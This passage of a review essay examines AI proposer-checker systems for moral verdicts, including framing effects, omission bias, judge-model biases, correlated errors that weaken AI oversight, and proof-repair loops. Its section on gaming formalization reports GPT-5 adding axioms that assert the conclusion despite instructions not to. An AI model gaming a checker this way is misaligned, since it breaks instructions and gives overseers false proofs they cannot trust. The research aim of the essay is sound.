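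This works only if the person really checks. Rivelli considers the objection that a committee would approve whatever the model proposed, and replies that this would be harder if the committee had competing options and explicit steps to examine and had to write its own argument. These measures are reasonable, but Rivelli reports no test of them, and the committee could ask a language model to draft its argument too.

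Of the 34 accepted proposals in the weak proposer's case, 18 are good and 16 are bad. If a reviewer approves 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones, the reliability formula gives a small increase in the share of good proposals, from 53% to 54%. If the reviewer approves only 30% of the bad ones, the share rises to 78%.

### When to abstain or refer

A reliability figure can also tell a system when not to release an accepted verdict. Suppose a good verdict brings a benefit $B$, a bad one does harm $C$, and abstaining counts as zero. If accepted verdicts are good with probability $r$, releasing one is worthwhile on average only if

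$$rB > (1-r)C, \quad\text{that is,}\quad r > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

When a bad verdict does four times as much harm as a good one does good, $r$ has to exceed 80%. The proposer with 87% reliability meets this threshold, and the one with 53% doesn't, however many attempts it makes. This also explains why Stroebl and colleagues found that zero attempts can be best.

Abstaining can have a negative value rather than zero. If a patient will die within the hour, it may be as bad as giving the wrong verdict. The calculation then favours releasing a less reliable verdict or, better, calling a doctor immediately. It also requires a moral judgment about how much worse it is to override a competent refusal than to let a confused patient die.

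Referral makes most sense when a person can supply information that the check assumes. Sigloch and Benzmüller's system, for example, passes unresolved discrepancies to the user for correction. In the fever case, a prover could pass the argument to a doctor along with the premises that only a person can confirm: that the patient is not competent, and that incompetence cancels a refusal. The doctor should also see which premises the model added during repair and how many attempts it needed, since a verdict that passed on the fifth attempt deserves less trust than one that passed on the first.

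## Biases in the proposer, in the checker and in both

A checker is most useful when it catches the mistakes its proposer tends to make. But both parts have biases, meaning their errors tend to go in a particular direction instead of being random. If both are biased in the same direction, the checker will approve the proposer's typical mistakes.

### How the telling changes the verdict

Models can judge the same moral conflict differently when it is told differently. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measures how often this happens, using 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, the Reddit forum about personal conflicts that Munir and colleagues also used. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the posts in 11 ways intended to leave the conflict unchanged. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5-72B) then decided whether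 to blame the poster, the other party, both or neither. The researchers also varied the format of the question on a smaller sample.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (cases where three identical runs disagreed) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| A remark suggesting who was at fault | 10.8% |
| The point of view | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving a verdict | 22.8% |
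| The instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| The model received the post with no instructions | 55.0% |

Trivial edits changed verdicts no more often than asking again did, but retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of them. Some of those changes could reflect good judgment, because a neutral account deserves more trust than the word of someone defending themselves. But 21.3% of verdicts also changed when the rewrite kept the first person and mainly removed the forum's jargon. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such rewrites can subtly alter how deliberate an act seems.

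The 55% figure is less exact because, without instructions, the models gave free-form advice, which GPT-4.1-mini then sorted into the verdict categories. Two people who sorted 100 of the same responses agreed on only 66% of them. Still, the share of responses that blamed the poster alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, too large a drop for sorting errors to explain. A proposer-checker system usually needs a definite label, so it may extract a verdict that the same model would not have given in conversation.

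One poster questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the person it is talking to, would have the opposite effect. Across all the posts, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the poster by 1.9 percentage points, and a remark that other people blamed the poster raised it by 4.3.

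Most of the instability was in close cases. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts against the other party. A model that gave varying answers to the original post was also more likely to change its verdict after a rewrite. Running a case several times is therefore an easy way to find verdicts that a person should review.

Longer reasoning didn't solve the problem, as four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a judge model check 9,831 reasoning traces from three of these models for signs of re-examination, such as going back over the facts or considering another interpretation. It found such signs in 45.8% of the traces. This figure includes superficial hedging, so the share of traces in which the model seriously reconsidered its verdict is probably lower.

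Models were less consistent in cases where they re-examined their verdicts. When a model re-examined its verdict under all three formats, it reached the same verdict each time in 37.9% of cases, compared with 76.2% when it never re-examined. Re-examination may not be the cause of the inconsistency. When one model re-examined a case, the others usually did too, which suggests that they were responding to the difficulty of the case.

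Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that language models' moral answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

### A preference for doing nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. People have this bias, and language models seem to have it more strongly. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with 285 Americans and found that the models endorsed inaction more often in moral dilemmas. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Such a model might say no when asked whether to give a feverish patient a treatment, and also say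 no when asked whether to withhold it.

Chatbot training is the likely source of both biases. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had them. The version without that training did not, and neither did one trained on data from psychology experiments. This is good evidence about Llama 3.1, but other companies train their models differently.

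In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend could euthanise a badly injured deer. In the first question the friend will wait for instructions, and in the second the friend will go ahead unless stopped.

| Will you have your friend euthanise the deer? | Will you stop your friend from euthanising the deer? | Classification |
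| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Consistently for euthanasia |
| No | Yes | Consistently against euthanasia |
| No | No | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Action bias |

The rate of omission bias ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3-12B. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones from the same family. Llama 3.1's rate was 49.1% with 8 billion parameters and 11.0% with 70 billion. A model with a low rate can still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed action bias in another 22.7% of pairs. The rates also overstate how common the problem is in general, because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which simulated adherents of five moral theories disagreed. The average rate was 30% on those dilemmas and 17% in random samples from the wider pool.

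I see two problems with the measure. First, inaction is always the "no" answer, so the test can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Also asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would help. Second, answering "no" twice isn't always a mistake, because someone can reasonably refuse to order a killing without feeling bound to prevent one. That defence is much weaker for the feverish patient, because whether a nurse has already scheduled the treatment doesn't affect whether the patient is competent to refuse it.

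### Too decisive, or not decisive enough

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney, using scenarios that people had judged in earlier studies. Human answers went against the majority choice 17.3% of the time. For the models, the figure was between 0.2% and 6.2%.

This comparison sets the disagreement among many people against repeated answers from one model. A single person might be just as consistent, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the models were overconfident. A version in which respondents could flip a coin gives better evidence. People used this option in most scenarios, while the models rarely did, even when the researchers replaced it with wording such as "Both patients are too similar".

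Many of the models also based their choice on one attribute, regardless of the others. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. People generally preferred the younger patient too, but might choose the older one if the younger one drank heavily and had a serious illness.

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open models on 3,960 human decisions. The models began to choose the coin, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Matching how often people hesitate is therefore not enough for a system that refers uncertain cases to a doctor. It may not be the right target either, because people may flip a coin to avoid responsibility, as Hosseini suggests in *Who gets the kidney?*, a university news report (Fetzer, 2026).

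Newer results suggest that decisiveness depends heavily on the model and the question. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested 19 model configurations on a different kidney question, in which only one of the patients had a history of harmful behaviour. Two-thirds of people gave the kidney to the patient without that history. Many models preferred to choose at random and described allocation based on behaviour as unjust, although Llama 4 Scout almost always made the same choice as the human majority. The models in *Act or Escalate?* referred most of their dilemmas to a person. A hospital would therefore have to measure decisiveness on its own cases.

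### What judge models favour

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews evidence that judge models favour answers in certain positions, longer answers, eloquent but less accurate answers, and answers from their own model family. Presenting each pair of answers in both orders, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did, controls for position bias. Length bias is harder to control for, because a longer moral argument may contain more of the relevant considerations.

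Researchers have argued most about self-preference. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that language models acting as judges favoured their own news summaries, and that those better at recognising their own writing favoured it more. But a judge may also choose its own bad answer because a question that was too hard for it to answer may be too hard for it to judge. These results therefore don't necessarily rule out using one model as both proposer and checker.

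Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated a judge's preference for its own answers from its uncertainty. They took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one, replaced it with a bad answer from another model, and measured how much less often the judge chose the replacement. When they reproduced four earlier studies this way, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and half of the experiments' results were no longer statistically significant.

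What remains may matter more for stronger judges. These are the results for three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness:

| Judge | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's bad answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge performed close to chance. The largest made far fewer mistakes, but about half of its remaining tendency to choose its own bad answers was real self-preference. These results come from one model family on one dataset, so extrapolating to current models would be rash.

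Other recent work also suggests that self-preference is weaker than researchers first thought. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that judge models share a preference for model-written text, but it found no detectable extra preference for a judge's own model. The shared preference would still put a doctor's argument at a disadvantage against a machine's. However, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even when judges applied a rubric, and it was stronger for outputs that the judge recognised as its own.

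Judges also give too much weight to other opinions. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges with access to a database both confirmed that a program had moved all 200 records correctly. One had also received a false warning, supposedly from an expert screening, and it lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70 and failed the program. Similarly, if a moral checker is told that an ethics committee had doubts, it may reject a sound argument without finding a flaw in it.

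### The choices inside a symbolic checker

An argument's eloquence doesn't affect a theorem prover, but the prover applies its designers' choices to every case, including their choice of what counts as wrong. Logic-Explainer recognises six kinds of violation, including violations of authority. If a nurse refuses an order to restrain a calm patient, the system could classify the refusal as a violation unless someone has written an exception for unjust orders. Deciding whether to program that exception requires a moral judgement.

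Word similarity can introduce prejudice that nobody wrote down. Logic-Explainer's solver compares words by how they occur in text. If that text often mentions a certain nationality alongside theft, the solver could score the two as similar, and "a man of that nationality took a coat" might pass the threshold for a violation when "a man took a coat" would not. Designers can test for this by changing only the group named in a sentence and rerunning the proof, much as Jiang and colleagues varied the group in Delphi's human-rights test.

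The logic itself can contain a moral theory. KD rules out real conflicts of duty, such as that of the doctor who made two incompatible promises. System E makes an act obligatory if it occurs in all the best situations. If a designer ranks situations by how well everyone fares, and in all the best ones a nurse stays through the night after a 12-hour shift, the system makes staying obligatory and forbids going home. Most people would call staying admirable but optional. Ranking situations only by whether people fulfil their duties avoids this, but the designer must then decide beforehand what the duties are.

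People can at least read these choices and object to a particular rule, whereas a judge model's preferences among arguments are much harder to object to.

### Human checkers and suspicion of AI

People are also biased about the source of an argument. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked participants to read answers to moral and non-moral scenarios, guess whether a person or an AI had written each one, and say whether they agreed with it. The AI texts came from two models of the GPT-3.5 era. Participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other.

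Participants agreed less with answers they believed came from AI, regardless of who had written them. Yet in emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to save five people, they agreed more with the AI's answers than with the human ones. This preference was significant only for the newer model. For that model and those dilemmas, the bias against supposed AI answers was not significant.

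Because participants formed their own beliefs about the source, the experiment doesn't establish whether they disliked an answer because they thought it came from AI or attributed it to AI because they disliked it. Showing the same answer to different people with randomly assigned source labels would settle this.

If the belief does reduce agreement, the effect could be larger in a hospital, where doctors know that every proposal comes from a machine. They would then reject more good proposals. Garcia and colleagues didn't test doctors or current models, and a busy doctor might instead approve whatever appears on the screen.

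### When both parts make the same mistake

How much does it matter if the proposer and checker share a bias? Suppose each answers a yes-or-no moral question, and the system accepts the proposer's verdict when the two answers match. Each part errs on a share $q$ of cases. Let $X$ be 1 when the proposer errs and 0 otherwise, and let $Y$ be the same for the checker. The correlation between their errors is the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ divided by their common variance:

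$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both err}) - q^2}{q(1-q)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\text{both err}) = q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q)$$

If the proposer and the checker each err on 20% of cases ($q = 0.2$) and their errors are independent, both err on $0.2^2 = 4\%$ of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both err on $0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 12\%$. Each still errs on 20% of cases overall, which determines how often only one errs and how often neither does.

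| Outcome in 100 cases | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right, so the system accepts a right verdict | 64 | 72 |
| Both wrong, so the system accepts a wrong verdict | 4 | 12 |
| Only the proposer is wrong, so the system rejects its verdict | 16 | 8 |
| Only the checker is wrong, so the system rejects a right verdict | 16 | 8 |
| Share of accepted verdicts that are right | 64 of 68 (94%) | 72 of 84 (86%) |

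The proposer alone is right 80% of the time, and correlated errors cut the benefit of checking from 14 percentage points to 6. The checker is 80% accurate in both cases, but it accepts 4 of the proposer's 20 wrong answers when their errors are independent and 12 of the 20 when they are correlated. A hospital that used the first rate in the reliability formula would greatly overestimate the system's reliability. It can only find the second rate by testing the checker on this proposer's mistakes.

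Correlated errors can also make a system look better, because it rejects fewer correct verdicts and accepts more verdicts overall. Doctors would see fewer interruptions and might conclude that the checker had improved.

The calculation is less pessimistic if there are more than two possible answers. If an act can be forbidden, permitted or required, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, in which case the system rejects the verdict.

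### How similar models' errors are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random wrong answers. On a second set, with more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

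A judge without an answer key accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself and rejects right answers to questions it would have got wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. If a hospital upgrades only its proposer, the old checker may start rejecting better verdicts because they differ from its own.

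Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity by how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models. In the correlated example above, the proposer and checker agree on 84% of cases and would agree on 68% by chance, so $\kappa = 0.16/0.32 = 0.5$, the same as the correlation. The full version also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

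Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models on difficult questions. One judge, Qwen 2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from Qwen 2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the smaller Qwen scored 41% and Llama 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

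A later study reached much the same conclusion about panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. With $k$ judges and an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

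The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the questions. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the panel above the equivalent of $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, independent votes.

Some of these errors may be defensible, because Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the reference standard and people often disagreed about the sentences. The same difficulty would be worse in ethics. None of these studies tested moral judgment, so the correlation there is unknown. If it were also 0.39, 87% of the accepted verdicts in the earlier calculation would be right.

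### Using a different model family

Evidence from non-moral tasks suggests that using a checker from a different company than the proposer reduces shared errors only a little. In Kim and colleagues' data, sharing a company was associated with 2 to 7 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, after controlling for other factors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

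The four models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study came from different companies, and pairs of them gave the same moral verdict on an average of 71% of posts. A checker from a different model family would therefore flag a fair number of cases for a person to review. It would help less with omission bias, which Lee and colleagues found in all eight of their models. If the proposer and checker both lean towards doing nothing, the checker won't object when a feverish patient goes untreated, even if it comes from a different company.

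### Using a different kind of checker

A prover or a set of rules should make different mistakes from a language model because it works differently. The best evidence for this in moral reasoning is the hybrid version of Delphi, which was more accurate than Delphi alone on difficult queries but less accurate on ordinary ones, so its rules evidently made different errors from the model.

The proposer and checker are also only partly separate. In Logic-Explainer, GPT-3.5 writes and translates the facts that the prover uses. If its output includes the false assumption that an elderly patient must be confused, the prover uses that assumption as a premise. The prover would be more likely to expose the error if another model or a person did the translation.

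Two checkers can have different designs and still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models built to make decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even after the researchers warned them about overly literal reading, one suspected cause. The task wasn't a moral one, but the result is a good reason to measure shared errors instead of inferring independence from the design.

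### Using varied people

People's errors seem to be less alike than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In Kohli's study, the human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

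The kidney studies show that people disagree with each other on moral questions more than one model disagrees with itself, so a panel can at least reveal that a case is contested. They don't show that a varied panel makes better decisions. Dickerson and colleagues also warn that their human data came mainly from Western, educated and relatively wealthy populations. Ten doctors from the same hospital may share a view about when a patient's confusion invalidates their refusal, and adding an eleventh would change little. Including former patients or disability advocates seems more promising, but the support for this comes from general arguments about diversity, not from a test of moral checkers.

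### Hiding information from the checker

Blind checking means withholding information that could sway the checker but has no bearing on the argument, such as who wrote it or how another judge scored it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) supports hiding the author. Without labels, judges showed no significant self-preference once the researchers controlled for quality and each judge's severity, but labels saying "self" or "other" introduced bias. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores compromise a judge's independence, which supports hiding them too. Both results come from general work on judge models.

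Hiding the author from people is harder. Garcia and colleagues shortened some AI answers and added typing errors, which made them harder to identify as AI. Participants still agreed less with answers they thought came from AI. A hospital could mix in proposals written by doctors so that reviewers can't assume the source, then reveal each proposal's source after they have recorded their judgment.

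None of this removes an error that the proposer and checker share. Varying the question as well may help. A hospital could ask both models whether to start the feverish patient's treatment, and then whether to cancel it if it were already scheduled. If either model both times recommends leaving things as they are, the case goes to a doctor. Lee and colleagues designed a moral test of this kind to measure bias, not to filter verdicts. On their dilemmas, it would flag 11% of answer pairs from Llama 3.1-70B and 55% from Gemma 3-12B.

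Lee and colleagues also tried prompts that encouraged models to consider moral principles before answering yes or no. These prompts reduced omission bias and made answers more consistent, but sometimes increased action bias. A designer who tracked only omission bias could end up with a system that starts a treatment when asked to start it and cancels the same treatment when asked to cancel it.

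## Repeated revision of a single moral argument

As in the theorem-prover systems, the proposer can revise a rejected argument and resubmit it for checking over several rounds. This changes the argument's text but not the model's weights.

Suppose a model has to justify treating the feverish patient who refused, and its first draft relies on the patient's age. Revision may replace this with a much better reason, that the patient is not competent to refuse. It may also make a good argument worse, or alternate between "the patient refused" and "the patient will die" without settling. Revision may even change the question, for example by proving that the staff may treat the patient when the question was whether they must.

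*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) measured some of these outcomes for a loop that translates sentences into logic and revises the translation using a prover's feedback. On a sample from e-SNLI, a dataset of everyday inferences, revision corrected 16% of the translations and broke another 8% that had been correct. The loop also began to repeat itself on this dataset, where 99.1% of first revisions were new but only 39.2% of second revisions were. On two mathematical datasets, revision broke none of the sampled translations, but moral arguments are closer to everyday language.

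The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that models can make their answers worse when they correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that almost all new systems therefore use an external signal, such as a solver's output. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a model can't find a mistake caused by a gap in its own knowledge. If the patient refused the same treatment in writing last week and the model hasn't received that document, rereading its own argument won't reveal the refusal.

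### A stable score and a correct verdict

In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model repeatedly revises its answers with only a general instruction each round, such as to make sure its answer is unbiased, and no specific feedback. They used 10 rounds for two writing tasks, one of which was making text less toxic, and 5 rounds for four other tasks: answering questions that test for social bias, resisting attempts to elicit harmful answers, and two tasks with images. They tested the small model Zephyr-7B on the text tasks and GPT-4 on the image tasks.

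Scores improved and then levelled off, typically after the first round on multiple-choice tasks and after about six rounds on detoxification. Liu and colleagues think the repeated instruction activates a moral concept inside the model, which reduces the model's uncertainty and makes its answers vary less. They measured the concept by comparing the model's internal activity with a pattern associated with non-toxic text. A simple classifier used changes in this measure to predict, with 83% accuracy, whether uncertainty had fallen between two rounds. This is evidence that the two are linked, but not that one causes the other. The evidence is weaker if uncertainty fell most of the time, because always guessing "fell" might then be nearly as accurate.

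With immoral instructions in every round, the measure also reached a plateau, but at a more toxic level than without any instructions. Immoral instructions inserted only at rounds 2, 5 and 8 immediately moved the measure towards toxicity, even after rounds of moral instructions. A plateau therefore shows only that repeating the instruction has stopped making a difference, and the answer may still be wrong. A model told in every round to respect patients' wishes might settle on leaving the feverish patient untreated, while one told to prevent harm might settle on treatment.

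An argument's score can stay the same across revisions while its verdict changes. For example, a judge model might give 8 out of 10 to an argument for treatment, and 8 again to a revision that argues against treatment. Designers should therefore record the verdict and its main reasons in every round.

The improvements can also be shallow. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) found that models often added text to a response without recognising the immoral statement in it. A hospital's model might add a sentence about dignity to an argument that still leaves out what the patient wants.

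### Changing ethical frameworks

Even within one answer, a model may appeal to duties in one step and consequences in the next. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave GPT-5, Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen 2.5-72B 1,200 moral scenarios and asked them to reason in four steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, and reach a judgment. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories according to how much the step relied on each.

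The highest-scoring theory changed between consecutive steps 55.4% to 57.7% of the time. Only about one answer in six kept the same highest-scoring theory throughout.

Most of these changes probably aren't drift, meaning changes that no new fact or better reason explains. All three models moved towards utilitarianism at the step where the prompt asked for multiple perspectives. The leading theory also typically received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a slight change of emphasis could count as a switch. Moving between theories can also be an ordinary way to weigh a case, as when a doctor considers the patient's rights, then the risk of death, then what a compassionate person would do.

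Human annotators judged 94.4% of the switches they reviewed to be logically justified. The automated score for justified switches was only about 0.19 out of 1, and even that is inflated because answers with no switches automatically received a 1. These made up 17.7% of Llama's answers, which implies an average of about 0.02 for the rest. The annotators' standard almost certainly differed from the scoring model's. Perhaps the model's score depended on an explicit reason for each switch, while the annotators accepted a new consideration as a reason in itself.

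Forcing the models to use one theory didn't help. In a separate test of six OpenAI models, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 53.8% to 60.8% when they could use any theory. When they had to use a single theory, accuracy was 53.4% with step-by-step reasoning and 54.0% without it.

Some evidence links switching theories to less stable verdicts. Huang and colleagues tried three kinds of persuasion on each of 40 answers. The models changed or modified their position in 88.3% of attempts when the original answer had switched theories, compared with 68.3% when it had been consistent. This difference is less certain than it looks, because the significance test treated all 120 attempts as independent although they came from 40 answers. Changing a verdict in response to a good argument can also be a strength.

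*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five models' answers with and without extra reasoning. Their verdicts changed in 1% to 9% of 100 scenarios, while the ethical theory they named as the basis changed in 9% to 19%. This could mean that extra reasoning often leads a model to justify the same verdict differently. But the named theory also varied between identical runs in 4 to 22 scenarios, depending on the model and mode, so some of the changes in theory are probably noise.

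### When repair becomes rationalisation

Rationalisation means choosing reasons because they support a conclusion one has already reached. A loop that must complete a proof can easily produce it, because it starts with the conclusion and looks for whatever premise is missing. Suppose the premises in the fever case are:

1. The patient refused while severely confused, and the treatment would save their life.
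2. If a refusal binds, you ought not to treat.
3. If a treatment would save a patient's life and their refusal does not express autonomy, you ought to treat.

These premises don't settle the case, but one more is enough to prove either verdict.

| Conclusion the loop has to prove | Premise it adds | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You ought to treat | Confused refusals do not express autonomy | Valid proof |
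| You ought not to treat | Every refusal binds | Valid proof |

Each set of premises is consistent, so both proofs pass. Together, the two additions would produce a contradiction in the standard deontic logic KD, but a system that tries to prove only one conclusion would never detect it.

People often leave out premises they take for granted, so a revision can reasonably add one. But the added premise should be plausible apart from its usefulness in the proof, and applying it to other cases can test this. "Every refusal binds" is implausible because it would let a toddler veto a vaccination. "Confused refusals do not express autonomy" is much more plausible, but it needs an exception for a confused patient who is repeating a refusal made while lucid.

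Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, used 303 logic problems to test how often models add unsupported premises. In one set-up, a model translated the premises and conclusion into the proof language Lean. It then received this translation with instructions to write a proof without changing the axioms. GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Of the 105 additions analysed, 59 simply stated the conclusion. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in only some runs, the runs with added axioms averaged 2.06 proof attempts, compared with 1.31 for the runs without. This suggests that GPT-5 tended to add axioms after a proof had failed.

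DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated both into the same formula, which made the proof trivial. GPT-5 kept them distinct and added the conclusion as an axiom, but still answered "Uncertain".

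Models don't always behave this way. Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic cheating when the models wrote the translation and proof together, even when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models usually reported that they couldn't prove the conclusion. But these were logic problems with fixed answers. A missing moral premise is easier to supply, because so many moral premises are at least arguable.

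### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers also revise principles to fit their conclusions. Many consider this legitimate as part of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and judgments until they agree. Nelson Goodman proposed the idea for logic, and John Rawls made it famous in ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that the judgments can be general as well as particular. The judgments are the views a person actually holds, and the principles are meant to represent those views.

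Unlike proof repair, this process can change the verdict as well as the premises. A new principle also has to fit the person's other judgments, so "every refusal binds" would have to fit their judgment about the toddler.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the method into a formal model. A simulated reasoner has a set of commitments $C$, which are the sentences it accepts, and a theory $T$, which is a set of principles. It starts with commitments $C_0$ and tries to maximise

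$$Z = \alpha_A\,A(C,T) + \alpha_S\,S(T) + \alpha_F\,F(C \mid C_0)$$

"Account" ($A$) measures how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. "Systematicity" ($S$) is higher when a few principles have many implications. "Faithfulness" ($F$) measures how well the current commitments preserve the original ones. The weights $\alpha$ add up to 1.

The reasoner keeps its commitments fixed and picks the theory with the best score. It then keeps that theory fixed and picks the commitments that score best with it. It repeats both steps until nothing changes. The process always ends, because the score never falls and the number of possible states is finite.

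One published example uses abstract sentences, which the fever case can illustrate. The reasoner accepts that every refusal binds, that a lucid patient's refusal binds, that the feverish patient's refusal doesn't, and that staff should check competence before acting on a refusal. The first and third commitments contradict each other. The principle "a refusal binds exactly when the patient is competent" explains the last three commitments, so the reasoner adopts it and gives up the claim that every refusal binds.

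This result depends on the weights, which were 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. A higher weight on faithfulness might preserve more of the reasoner's original commitments but produce a less systematic theory.

In another example, two incompatible principles each explain three of five starting commitments and contradict one. They score equally well, so the program chooses one at random. The choice determines which commitment the reasoner rejects, and either result is a stable equilibrium.

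Across 500 random starting points, 95% of the simulations ended at the highest possible score. But the score measures fit, simplicity and closeness to the starting commitments, so a reasoner that starts with a consistent set of prejudices may end up with the same prejudices, better organised. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) proposes using a broader version of the method for language models, in which background theories with independent support also constrain the result. In the fever case, these could include medical evidence about how confusion affects decisions.

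### Whether reasoners reach the same equilibrium

Later simulations with the same model compared pairs of reasoners that started with different random commitments on the same topic. Among 2,444 pairs in which each reasoner had exactly one fully coherent end point, only 648 (27%) reached the same one. The share of pairs with compatible commitments, a weaker form of agreement, rose from 7% to 31%.

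The simulations also covered every possible starting point on 30 topics. For a typical topic, about 870 starting points led to only 22 different coherent end points, so the method rules out a great many positions. However, on every topic, each sentence was accepted at some end point and rejected at another. Reasoners with different enough starting points could therefore reach opposite answers to any question.

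These percentages may not carry over to other settings. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) found that the model's behaviour depends heavily on details such as the weights and the number of sentences, and they drew no general conclusion about how well it performs.

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) describes a different simulation, in which ten reasoners consider cases one at a time. When an intuition conflicts with a reasoner's rule, the reasoner can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the rule or change how strictly it applies the rule. With different starting rules, the ten reasoners reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. They could diverge even with the same rule and the same intuitions, because each conflict required a choice and the effects of these choices accumulated.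 More intuitions usually made agreement less likely, because they created more conflicts.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed their simulation so that every reasoner reached an equilibrium. They note that the method itself does not stop a person from oscillating between views or remaining undecided.

This suggests that a hospital should run the same moral argument through the loop several times, changing the order of the relevant cases each time. If the runs end with different verdicts, a verdict's stability within a single run is poor evidence that it is right.

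### Extending a charter of values

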